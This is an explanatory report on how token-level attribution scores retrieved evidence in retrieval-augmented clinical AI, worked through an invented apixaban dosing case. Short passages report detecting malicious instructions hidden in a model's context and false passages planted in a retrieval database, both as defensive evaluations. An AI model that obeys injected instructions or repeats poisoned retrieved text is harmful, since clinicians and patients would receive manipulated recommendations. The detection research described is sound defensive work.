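# Token-level attribution of retrieved evidence in clinical AI recommendations: how it works, what it shows and how clinicians use it

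## How a retrieval-based clinical system answers, and what it means for evidence to shape the answer

Token-level attribution methods estimate how much each small piece of a retrieved source text contributed to a language model's output. In medicine, they apply to systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds documents and a language model answers with them in its input. The documents may be passages from clinical guidelines or records of earlier patients, and the answer may be a diagnosis, a care plan or a dose. The methods give each piece of retrieved text an attribution score, a number for how much that piece raised or lowered the probability of a chosen part of the output. An interface can then show the scores as highlights beside the recommendation.

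Highlights of this kind are easy to misread because their meaning depends on the software. A phrase may be highlighted because it resembles the clinician's question, because it agrees with the answer, or because the answer would have been different without it. A single dosing decision can show how much these differ.

### A dosing question

The patient here is invented; the dosing rule is real. A patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, is 82 years old and weighs 58 kg. The patient's serum creatinine, a blood measure that rises as the kidneys weaken, is 1.1 mg/dL. A clinician asks a RAG system what dose of the anticoagulant apixaban to prescribe, and the search step returns three texts:

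- Passage A, from a drug label, gives the dose as 5 mg twice daily, reduced to 2.5 mg twice daily when at least two of three criteria hold: age 80 or more, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more.
- Passage B, from another body's guideline, repeats the rule.
- Case C is the record of an 84-year-old with atrial fibrillation who weighed 71 kg, had a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL and received 5 mg twice daily.

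The right dose is 2.5 mg, because the patient meets the criteria for both age and weight. The patient in case C met only the age criterion, so 5 mg was the right dose for that patient. Case C is therefore potentially misleading evidence, because the two patients have similar records but need different doses.

Passage A follows the US label for Eliquis (apixaban's brand name), the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, revised in April 2025. Passage B follows the European Society of Cardiology's atrial fibrillation guideline (ESC, 2024), which has the same two-of-three rule but gives the creatinine threshold in different units, as 133 µmol/L. A dose that is too high or too low can harm the patient. Apixaban can cause fatal bleeding, according to the label, and the ESC guideline warns that unjustified dose reductions are frequent and raise the risk of stroke without lowering the risk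 of bleeding.

### Tokens and log-probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token in a recommendation therefore depends on all the text before it, including the earlier words of the answer.

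These probabilities depend on the context and on knowledge in the weights. The context is everything in the model's input for one answer: the instructions, the clinician's question and the retrieved passages. Knowledge in the weights is what the model learned in training, stored in the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and the model can use it without any retrieved text. The output does not show which of these sources a given word came from, and attribution methods are meant to provide that information.

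Suppose the answer so far is "The recommended dose is", and the model's vocabulary splits "2.5" into three tokens: "2", the decimal point and "5". The choice between the two doses then depends almost entirely on the next token. Say the model gives "2" a probability of 0.80 and "5" a probability of 0.15, with the remainder spread over other tokens. Little else makes sense after "2", so the decimal point and the final "5" might each get 0.99. The probability of "2.5" is then 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.78.

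Products of this kind shrink quickly as the text gets longer, so researchers work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to a piece of text. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a context x and output tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ:

ln P(y | x) = ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

For "2.5" that comes to −0.223 − 0.010 − 0.010 = −0.243. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and lower numbers mean less likely text. Differences are measured in nats. A fall of 0.69 nats halves the probability, and one nat divides it by about 2.7.

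A score in nats depends on the ratio between two probabilities. A fall from 0.80 to 0.40 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 are both 0.69 nats, but the first could change the recommendation to 5 mg, while the second concerns a dose the model was already unlikely to write. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the starting probability and the target, which is the output words whose probability the score explains. In the example, the natural target is "2.5".

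### From the question to the recommendation

Before it can answer questions, a RAG system splits its library into searchable pieces. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on 300 guidelines from NICE, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The team split the documents at their headings, divided pieces longer than 600 tokens and merged pieces shorter than 200 with their neighbours, which produced 10,195 chunks. An embedding model then converted each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The same model converts the clinician's question, and the system retrieves the nearest chunks. Lewis and colleagues combined this with a keyword search, which helps catch rare medical terms. On 7,901 test queries, the right chunk came first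 81% of the time and was among the top ten 99.1% of the time. The software then puts the retrieved chunks and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes its answer.

Case C needs a second kind of library. *MED-COPILOT* (Chen, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that retrieves both guidelines and similar patients. Its guideline library holds 118 documents from the World Health Organization and 525 from NICE, more than 40 million tokens in all. The developers split these into units that each contain one recommendation, decision step or clinical scenario, and recorded each unit's source, section title and position. They also extracted the diseases, drugs and procedures in the text and the relations between them, such as "indication" and "contraindication", and linked them in a graph. A search can follow those links, which helps when a dose is in one section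 of a guideline and its exception is in another.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that converting narrative recommendations into structured relations for the graph may drop nuances of the full text. For example, if the conversion of the apixaban rule kept "age 80 or more" as a criterion for the lower dose but lost "at least two of", the result would be wrong for the patient in case C, and probably for many other people over 80.

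The patient side holds 36,000 cases. Half are intensive care records from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records, and half are synthetic cases generated by a patient simulator called Synthea. The developers rewrote all of them in the standard layout of a clinical note (what the patient reports, what the examination finds, the assessment, the plan). The system ranks cases against a new patient by combining keyword matches on things like diagnoses and interventions with similarity between embeddings. A "similar patient" shown to a clinician may therefore be synthetic. Even a real record only documents what a clinician once did, which is weaker evidence than a guideline about what to do now.

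The user can switch the guidelines or the cases on and off. The system gives the language model the query along with whatever is switched on, and the model answers from that. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4.1-mini answered 84.6% correctly with no retrieval, 88.5% with ordinary RAG and 91.2% with the full system. Adding only the similar patients gave 85.1% and adding only the guideline graph gave 87.0%, so on this test the system beat ordinary RAG only when it used both. Results like these are good evidence that retrieved text changes answers on average, but they don't show a clinician which text, if any, led the model to a particular dose for a particular patient.

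In its similar-patient panel, MED-COPILOT scores each clinical concept by how close its meaning is to the user's query, then colours it yellow for important or red for highly important. The score doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the highlights measure relevance to the question, not attribution. In the dosing example, "atrial fibrillation" in case C would probably turn red, and it would be the same colour whether the model wrote 2.5 mg or 5 mg. The highlights are still useful for reading a long record. The on-off switches come closer to attribution, since a user can compare the answers with and without the cases, but they only work on a whole category of evidence at a time.

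Some systems can answer without any retrieved text. *Guideline-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Ophthalmic Clinical Decision Support* (Chen, Cui and Cao, 2026) describes an eye-care system whose router sends some questions to the language model without a search. When the system does search, a second model, GPT-5.2, discards irrelevant guideline pages, and if too little remains, the system again answers directly. No guideline page can have caused these direct answers, which come from the question, the instructions and the knowledge in the model's weights, so an accurate display would have nothing to highlight.

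### Cause, support and correctness

A clinician who looks at the evidence beside a recommended dose of "2.5 mg twice daily" might want to know which text caused the system to give that dose, which text supports it, or whether it is right. Software that answers one of these questions often appears to answer all three.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that caused a model's output from sources that support it. Its framework takes a stretch of output z, together with the question and the rest of the answer, and a source s. A function v(z, s), called an evaluator, scores the pair. The choice of evaluator determines the kind of attribution.

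Corroborative attribution identifies text that supports the output, whether or not the model used it. Its evaluator returns 1 if s corroborates z and 0 otherwise. Worledge and colleagues list three common standards for corroboration: the words of z appear verbatim in s, z is a valid paraphrase of something in s, or z follows logically from s. The choice of standard matters in the dosing example. The apixaban label also gives 2.5 mg twice daily as the dose after a hip or knee replacement, so a passage about surgical patients would pass the verbatim test despite being irrelevant to this patient. The logical test works better because passages A and B each imply 2.5 mg when combined with the age and weight in the clinician's question, while case C does not. The same passages would support the sentence if another model or a hospital pharmacist had written it, because corroboration doesn't depend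 on the model.

Contributive attribution identifies the text that caused the output, so its definition includes the model. The evaluator scores how important s was to model M in relation to z, from 0 to 1. Worledge and colleagues first define contributive attribution for training documents, by comparison with a model trained without s. In an appendix, they extend it to text in the context, by comparison with what the model would have written if s had not been in its input. RAG needs this second version, which requires no retraining.

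They also describe two ways to measure the difference a source makes. One is the change in the loss, which for a language model is the negative log-probability of the output. The other is whether the meaning of the output changes. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A source counts as contributing if the model without it would write "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would write "3,475,000 meters". Similarly, a passage has contributed to the meaning if removing it changes "2.5 mg twice daily" to "5 mg twice daily", but has only affected the wording if removing it gives "2.5 mg every 12 hours". Token-level scores usually follow the log-probability and, unlike scores on a scale from 0 to 1, can be negative. For example, passage A may raise the probability of "2.5" while case C lowers it.

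Suppose the apixaban rule appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model gives "2.5" a probability of 0.80 with or without the three texts. The answer is right, and passages A and B support it, but neither caused it. Citing passage A would give the clinician a valid reference but misrepresent where the dose came from. Researchers call this post-rationalisation. Suppose instead that the model copies case C and writes 5 mg. The answer is wrong, case C caused it, and neither passage containing the rule supports it. A contributive highlight would be most useful here, because it would lead the clinician to case C, which contains "71 kg".

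The prescription can also be wrong even when the passage that caused the answer supports it. Suppose the patient takes ketoconazole, an antifungal, and the search returned nothing about drug interactions. Passage A causes the model to write 2.5 mg, and passages A and B both support that dose. But the label advises against giving apixaban with ketoconazole and similar drugs to patients who are on the 2.5 mg dose. None of the retrieved passages mention this, so scoring them can't reveal it. A clinician has to know about the interaction or look it up, and may be less likely to check after seeing several passages that support the dose.

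### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution scores are explanations of a model's answer, and they can misdescribe how the model reached that answer even when it is correct for the patient. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which takes its definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use proxies for faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Plausibility is much easier to judge because researchers can ask people whether an explanation convinces them.

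Neither property guarantees a correct answer. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's prediction can be wrong even when the explanation of it is faithful, as when the system wrongly recommends 5 mg and highlights case C, which drove that answer. Such an explanation is still helpful to the clinician. An explanation that reads well but misrepresents what drove the answer is more worrying.

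*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that researchers often confuse two kinds of faithfulness: whether the output matches the material the user supplied, and whether it reflects the model's own decision process. Medical RAG papers tend to use the word in a sense close to the first. When Lewis and colleagues report 99.5% faithfulness for one model with retrieval, up 64.7 percentage points from the same model without it, they mean that the source text supports the answers. In this report's terms, that is corroboration. The result is valuable, but it does not show whether the model relied on the text.

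The difference has practical consequences even when the dose is correct. The system might write 2.5 mg and explain that the patient meets two criteria, age and weight. A pharmacist would accept that explanation, but the model might have produced "2.5" because of "82 years old" alone, with the weight having no effect on the probability. The explanation would then be plausible but unfaithful, though harmless for this patient. If the same model used this shortcut for the 84-year-old from case C, who weighs 71 kg, it would halve the dose without grounds, an error that the ESC guideline links to more strokes and no fewer bleeds.

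## Measuring a passage's contribution by taking it out

The most direct way to test whether a retrieved passage influenced a recommendation is to delete it and see whether the answer changes. All removal-based attribution methods do some version of this. The main difficulty is that retrieved passages often repeat one another, so deleting one may change almost nothing, and testing every combination of deletions takes far too many runs of the model.

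### Fixing the answer and deleting text

After the system has written its recommendation, the software deletes part of the context and runs the model on the shortened context followed by the original recommendation, word for word. The model computes the probability of each token in that recommendation given the remaining text, without generating anything new. The deleted text's score is the resulting fall in the target's log-probability. The score is negative if the log-probability rises, as it probably would if case C were deleted.

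Fixing the answer makes the runs comparable. If the model wrote a new answer each time, it might give the same dose in different words, or the same words at a much lower probability, and either change would be hard to interpret from the text alone.

One run gives a probability for every token in the answer, so the phrase being scored can be as short as "2.5". *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) lets the user pick any continuous stretch of the response and computes its probability given the response so far. The same runs can then score a different phrase with almost no extra computation, but dividing the context into smaller pieces usually takes more runs.

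The words before the target also stay in place. If "the reduced dose" appears in the answer before the number, that phrase will keep "2.5" probable after passage A is deleted, even if passage A is the reason the phrase is there.

### Leave-one-out and repeated evidence

The simplest removal-based method is leave-one-out, which deletes each piece of the context in turn. If q is everything that stays fixed, C is the set of pieces under test, sᵢ is one of them and y is the target, the score is:

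LOO(sᵢ) = ln P(y | q, C) − ln P(y | q, C without sᵢ)

Measuring the contributions of n pieces of context by removing each in turn takes n + 1 runs, one with the full context and one for each piece removed (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, *AttriBoT*, 2024).

In the dosing example, suppose the target is "2.5 mg" and the pieces under test are passages A and B. Case C stays in the context throughout, along with the question and the instructions. The model might give these (invented) values:

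| Guideline passages in the context | Log-probability of "2.5 mg" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| B only | −0.12 | 0.89 |
| A only | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| Neither | −1.60 | 0.20 |

Deleting A alone lowers the log-probability from −0.10 to −0.12, so A scores 0.02 nats. Deleting B alone lowers it to −0.13, so B scores 0.03. On a display that used these scores, both passages would look almost irrelevant. But deleting both lowers the log-probability by 1.50 nats and cuts the probability of the right dose from 0.90 to 0.20, because the model is left with the misleading case. The two scores add up to 0.05, a thirtieth of the joint effect.

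The scores are small because A and B contain the same rule and either one is enough. Each score correctly measures only how much less likely the dose would have been if the search had missed that one passage. A clinician who sees two faint highlights is more likely to conclude, wrongly, that the guidelines had little to do with the answer.

Repetition of this kind is common in RAG. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap. A search engine that ranks by similarity to the question will favour passages that resemble each other. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) explain in *Cited but Unused* that deletion scores can be small because the model can still produce the value from the remaining sources or from memory. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) also found, in *How Context Attribution Handles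 What the Model Already Knows*, that a low score can come from knowledge in the weights.

One alternative is to put only one passage in the context. With A alone, "2.5 mg" is 1.47 nats more likely than with neither passage, and with B alone it is 1.48 nats more likely, so both now look important. But this test fails when the answer depends on two texts together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another states that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie. The clinical equivalent would be a guideline that gives the three criteria in one passage and the reduced dose in another.

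### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles both situations by averaging over them. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are pieces of text and the winnings are the rise in the target's log-probability. If v(S) is the log-probability of the target when the context contains only the subset S of the n pieces, plus whatever stays fixed, the Shapley value of piece i is:

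φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. The second bracket is the gain from adding i to S. The first bracket is a weight. Weighting the gains this way gives the same result as adding the pieces to the context one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the gain from adding i.

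Two passages can be added in only two orders. If A comes first, it raises the log-probability from −1.60 to −0.13, a gain of 1.47. If A comes after B, it raises the log-probability from −0.12 to −0.10, a gain of 0.02. The same calculation for B gives a gain of 1.48 when B comes first and 0.03 when it comes second.

φ(A) = (1.47 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.745

φ(B) = (1.48 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.755

The two values add up to 1.50, the full effect of the guideline passages. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the target's log-probability with all the pieces and with none. This gives them a clear advantage over leave-one-out for a display, because they divide the credit for repeated evidence instead of losing it.

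Averaging also hides whether a recommendation needs both passages or just one of them. Suppose that A held only the criteria and B only the reduced dose, so that the log-probability was −0.10 with both passages and −1.60 with either or both missing. Each passage would then add 0 when included first and 1.50 when included second, giving it a Shapley value of 0.75. That is nearly the same as in the previous example, where either passage was sufficient. The leave-one-out scores do separate the two cases, at about 0.02 in the previous example and 1.50 in this one. A developer who wants to know whether a recommendation depends on a single fragile source would need both the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score.

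The bigger practical obstacle is the amount of computation. Each piece is either in or out, so n pieces have 2ⁿ subsets, and each subset needs its own run. The two passages needed four runs, and including case C as a third piece would take eight. If the three texts came to 20 sentences, calculating exact values for every sentence would take more than a million runs. Software therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of random orders, which takes roughly n runs per order. Wang and colleagues found that the estimates are inaccurate when few orders are sampled and that sampling many takes a lot of computation, especially when the context is long.

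### Estimating the scores from a few dozen runs

Several methods get useful scores from far fewer runs. Their developers tested them mostly on encyclopaedia questions, web searches and news summaries, so the results below show that the methods can work but not how well they work on clinical guidelines.

ContextCite takes a question, a finished response and a context divided into sentences. It keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability and records the probability of the target. After repeating this a few dozen times, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the target, ln(p / (1 − p)), from which sentences were kept. It uses log-odds because a linear model can predict values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. Each sentence's weight in the model is its attribution score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because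 Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, even in a long context.

This assumption is why a few runs are enough. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether ContextCite could find malicious instructions hidden in a context. For one type of attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the hidden instruction got the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, another small model, the figure for the same type of attack was 85%.

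A hidden instruction is fairly easy to identify because it is usually the only text that moves the model towards the attacker's answer, but repeated evidence is harder. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear assumption may fail when many sources contain the same information, and the dosing example shows how. A linear fit to the log-odds of the four results in the table, without LASSO, predicts that deleting passage A would cut the probability of "2.5 mg" from 0.95 to 0.78. The real fall is from 0.90 to 0.89. The fit also predicts 0.36 with neither passage, when the real figure is 0.20. Both passages get large weights, so the highlights would look sensible, but the weights don't predict the effect of any particular deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few random deletions to check the fit, which a clinical system could do automatically before showing any highlights.

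Random deletion wastes model runs on sentences that earlier runs have already shown to be irrelevant. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CAMAB, which uses the results of earlier deletions to choose each new one. A multi-armed bandit problem is like that of a gambler with a limited number of plays on a row of slot machines whose payouts are unknown. CAMAB takes the same input as ContextCite and also outputs one weight per sentence. It starts with a probability distribution over each sentence's weight, centred on zero. In every round it draws a random value from each distribution, keeps the sentences whose value is positive, runs the model on those, and updates the distributions with the result. Sentences that seem helpful therefore stay in more often, but uncertain ones still get tested.

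Pan and colleagues gave CAMAB, the bandit method, 20 to 60 runs and report that it needed up to 30% fewer runs for the same quality. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, they deleted the three top-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the response's average log-probability per token. The fall was 0.676 for CAMAB with 40 runs, and 0.666 with 60 runs for SHAP, a widely used tool for estimating Shapley values. With 100 runs, SHAP was slightly ahead, at 0.704 against 0.693. CAMAB is therefore most useful when only a few runs are possible.

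The method has two weaknesses that would matter for dosing. Once A and B both look helpful, it will seldom delete them together, so its information about the joint loss comes mainly from the early rounds. It also averages the log-probability over the whole response. In a 30-token recommendation, a fall of 1.50 nats in the one token that sets the dose lowers the average by only 0.05. A developer could avoid this dilution by applying the same formula to "2.5 mg" alone.

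### Searching long contexts in stages

Scoring large blocks of text first, then testing sentences only in the highest-scoring blocks, also saves runs. Liu and colleagues use this method in AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out scores for a given context, question and response. Suppose the context has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. Ordinary leave-one-out at the sentence level takes 101 runs. AttriBoT can instead delete each paragraph in turn, keep the two with the highest scores, and then test their 20 sentences in a context that contains only those two paragraphs. This takes 32 runs, 21 of them on a much shorter text.

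AttriBoT combines this with two other shortcuts. The first is to store and reuse the model's intermediate calculations for the text before each deletion. In theory this avoids about half the computation, and in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times as fast. The second is to have the large model write the answer and a smaller model from the same family calculate how the probability of that answer changes with each deletion. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Together the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, enough that scoring an answer takes less time than writing it.

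AttriBoT is faster, but it approximates leave-one-out, so it also gives low scores to passages A and B, which repeat the same evidence. The staged search could make this worse, because a first pass that gave the passages 0.02 and 0.03 might discard both before scoring their sentences. A high average correlation between the small and large models' scores also doesn't guarantee that both models rely on the same sentence for a particular patient's dose.

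TracLLM also narrows the search in stages, but it can use Shapley values to score the groups of texts. The user supplies the context, the answer and a number K, and the method returns the K texts that contributed most, with their scores. With 200 texts and K = 5, it starts with eight groups of 25, estimates a Shapley value for each group and keeps the five with the highest values. It splits those into ten groups of 12 or 13 and repeats the process until each remaining group contains one text. This takes roughly 60 runs for each random order in the Shapley estimate, compared with about 200 for ordinary sampling. The number of runs grows with K and with the logarithm of the number of texts.

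Wang and colleagues' TracLLM also averages only a passage's largest gains, for example the top 20%, whereas ordinary Shapley estimates average the gains from every order. In the dosing example, this would keep the orders in which A comes before B when scoring A, and those in which B comes before A when scoring B. The scores would be 1.47 and 1.48, which makes both passages easy to find. They no longer add up to 1.50, so presenting them as shares of the credit would be a mistake.

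For their main test on RAG, Wang and colleagues planted five false passages per question in a database, retrieved 50 texts and tried to identify the planted ones after the model had given the wrong answer. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, 89% of the texts that TracLLM picked were planted, against 24% for leave-one-out. Each planted passage could usually produce the wrong answer without the others, which is the same redundancy that hides passages A and B. This redundancy also explains why testing each text alone did almost as well as TracLLM, at 87%. Testing each text alone took 1.8 seconds per question, while TracLLM took 144. More than two minutes is a long wait for a clinician while prescribing, but it would be acceptable in a later investigation of a wrong dose.

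### Scoring tokens through nearest neighbours

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, score individual tokens in the context without deleting any text from the language model's input. They replace the language model with a much simpler predictor for which exact Shapley values take little computation.

The method first stores each context token with a vector that represents the text before it, for example from the start of the sentence. To explain one token of the answer, it makes a similar vector from the question and the answer so far, then finds the stored tokens whose preceding text is most similar. The simple predictor guesses that the next token of the answer will match these nearest neighbours. A context token gets a high score if adding it to the stored collection tends to make this guess correct. The method produces a score for every pair of context token and answer token,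 and developers can add these up to score phrases or sentences.

TokenShapley does not require rerunning the model with text removed. Once the stored vectors are prepared, the amount of computation with one nearest neighbour grows in proportion to the number of context tokens. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy 11 to 23% higher than existing methods on token-level attribution. On QuoteSum, a dataset in which people marked the source passage for each short answer, TokenShapley with Llama-3 identified the right passage 92.5% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a method based on the similarity of the model's internal vectors.

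These results are good evidence that the method can find where a quoted word appears, but weaker evidence that it can find what caused an answer, because the scores describe the nearest-neighbour predictor and the people who marked the passages judged the text, not the model. The method's formula also allows a positive score only for context tokens identical to the answer token. When the target is "2", the first token of "2.5", TokenShapley can highlight a matching "2" in passage A, but it cannot give positive scores to "age", "weight" or "kg". A clinician would therefore see where the guideline mentions the dose, but not why the dose applies to this patient.

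### Why most methods score sentences

The other methods usually work with sentences, partly because working with tokens takes more computation. If passages A and B and case C come to 20 sentences of 30 tokens each, leave-one-out takes 21 runs for sentences and 601 for tokens. For methods that sample combinations, the number of possible subsets grows much more. Pan and colleagues describe the sentence as a practical compromise, since a paragraph may be too coarse to show which statement mattered.

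Words also depend on one another more than sentences do. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to single words, it still matched or beat the methods they compared it with, but its scores predicted the effect of new deletions less accurately than sentence-level scores did. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, which undermines the assumption that only a few pieces matter, and that the strong links between words may make a linear model less accurate.

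The most serious problem for medicine is that deleting a word can change the meaning of what remains. Deleting "60 kg" from the weight criterion in passage A leaves "weight or less", which is ungrammatical, and the model's response to it may reveal little about the role of the number. Deleting "not" from a warning that a drug is "not recommended" turns the warning into a recommendation. The change can be hard to notice. Passage A requires that "at least two of three criteria hold". If the software deletes "two of", the passage requires that "at least three criteria hold", and the 82-year-old patient, who meets two, no longer qualifies for the lower dose. The probability of "2.5" might then fall sharply, but the fall would measure the effect of giving the model a false rule rather than the effect of withholding the true one.

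Sentences are safer units, but they aren't independent either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the software deletes the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John. In case C, deleting the sentence that introduces the 84-year-old could make it unclear who "weighed 71 kg", and the model might apply that weight to the current patient. The software could instead replace deleted text with a placeholder, but that is also unusual text and may affect the model.

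When one sentence contains a whole dosing rule, a high score shows that the rule mattered, but not whether the model used the age criterion, the weight criterion or both. A reasonable compromise is to score sentences first, then test words or phrases only within the few that score highest. In the 20-sentence example, testing every token in the top two sentences would add about 60 runs. Someone would still have to check that the text made medical sense after each deletion.

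### Which methods need log-probabilities

Leave-one-out, AttriBoT, ContextCite and CAMAB all need the probability of the fixed answer, as do the standard versions of Shapley sampling and TracLLM. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can calculate it. Users of a commercial model depend on what the provider's interface returns. Pan and colleagues found that many, but not all, commercial interfaces provide log-probabilities. Abbas and colleagues write that closed frontier models don't provide the values their method needs.

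The availability of log-probabilities can depend on the model and its settings. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from those models with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, which documents an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty. Even log-probabilities for newly written text may not be enough, because the model may write "5 mg" after a deletion, while the method requires the probability that the model still gave to the original "2.5 mg".

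There are ways around this, with some loss of accuracy. An open-weight model can score the commercial model's answer, but the scores then describe the open model. Liu and colleagues tested such substitutes only within the same model family. TokenShapley doesn't need answer probabilities because it works from vectors and matching tokens. Wang and colleagues also offer a version of TracLLM in which the model writes a new answer after each deletion. This version uses the BLEU score to measure how much the new answer's wording overlaps with the original.

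Word overlap is a poor way to compare doses. "2.5 mg twice daily" shares most of its words with "5 mg twice daily", but fewer with "2.5 mg every 12 hours", which means the same thing. A clinical system without access to log-probabilities would do better to extract the dose from each new answer and record whether it changed. That check would miss the small effects of deleting A or B alone, but it would probably detect the effect of deleting both, since the probability of "2.5 mg" then falls to 0.20.

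## Reading contributions from inside the model

Deletion methods change the input and record how the output changes. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also read the numbers it computes in between, and some methods use these to score every token in the context after a single run. Log-probabilities from a provider's interface aren't enough for this, which rules out most commercial models. The scores are also harder to interpret than deletion scores, because a number inside the model can be large and still have little effect on the answer.

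### Attention weights

A language model represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that moves information from one token to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head gives every token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it. The weight that token i gives to token j is:

α(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

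The head computes a query vector qᵢ from token i and a key vector kⱼ from token j, each containing d numbers. The sum runs over every position m up to i, so the weights add up to 1. The head then uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, transforms that average, and adds the result to token i's vector.

Suppose that, just before the model writes the dose, one attention head has a weight of 0.6 on "2.5" in passage A and 0.1 on "71" in case C. Highlighting the tokens in those proportions takes almost no extra computation, since the model has to compute the weights anyway. Software built for speed often discards them, however, so a developer may need a slower setting that keeps them. A weight of 0.6 doesn't mean that passage A supplied 60% of the answer, because the head adds little if the token's value vector is small, whatever the weight, and later layers may cancel what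 it adds. After a few layers, the vector at "2.5" also contains information from the text before it, so the weight can't distinguish the influence of the number from that of the criteria before it.

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. That year, Jain and Wallace published *Attention Is Not Explanation*, a study of text classifiers that predate today's language models. They found that they could often change the attention weights a great deal while the prediction stayed nearly the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each example, which doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce alternative weights consistently, those weights were less useful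 to a simpler classifier than the original ones. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be the only possible one. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes attention maps as a common way to explain language-based models in that field, but says their validity isn't fully established.

The practical test of attention weights for attribution is whether they predict the effect of deleting text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, 2025) note that simple attention-based methods are accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. One reason is that attention heads have different functions. In their example, the small model Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head puts high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the lengths in yards of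 the kicker's three field goals, while two others put high weights on seemingly unrelated text.

Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The score for a piece of context s is:

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θ(l, h) × A(l, h, s)

A(l, h, s) is the total weight that head h in layer l puts on the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the target. The coefficient θ(l, h) is the same for every question. The software finds the coefficients by deleting random pieces of context in a set of training examples and fitting θ so that the scores predict how the probability of the answer changes. Scoring a new answer then requires only its attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 performed about as well as methods that delete text for every answer, even for models where plain averaging was quite inaccurate, and that it was several times more efficient.

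This makes attention useful for predicting deletion scores with little compute, but the predictions depend on the examples used to fit the coefficients. A hospital that fitted them on encyclopaedia questions would have little reason to trust them for dosing rules until it had compared some of the predicted scores with scores from actual deletions.

### An attention-based audit of clinical summaries

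*Cite-While-You-Generate* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to link each sentence of a clinical summary to its sources in doctor-patient conversations or the findings sections of radiology reports. The system doesn't retrieve anything, but the same procedure could work on retrieved passages.

The software splits the source into sentences and averages the attention weights over all layers and heads. For each token in the summary, it takes the three source tokens with the highest average weights and assigns the summary token to the source sentence that most of them come from. It then cites a source sentence if at least 16% of the tokens in the summary sentence were assigned to that source sentence. The method needs no training and no extra runs of the model.

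The 16% rule removes stray matches, but it could also remove the evidence for a dose. In a 25-token recommendation, the display cites a source sentence only if at least four tokens point to it, and "2.5" has only three. If those three pointed to the dosing rule in passage A and the other 22 pointed elsewhere, the display wouldn't cite the rule.

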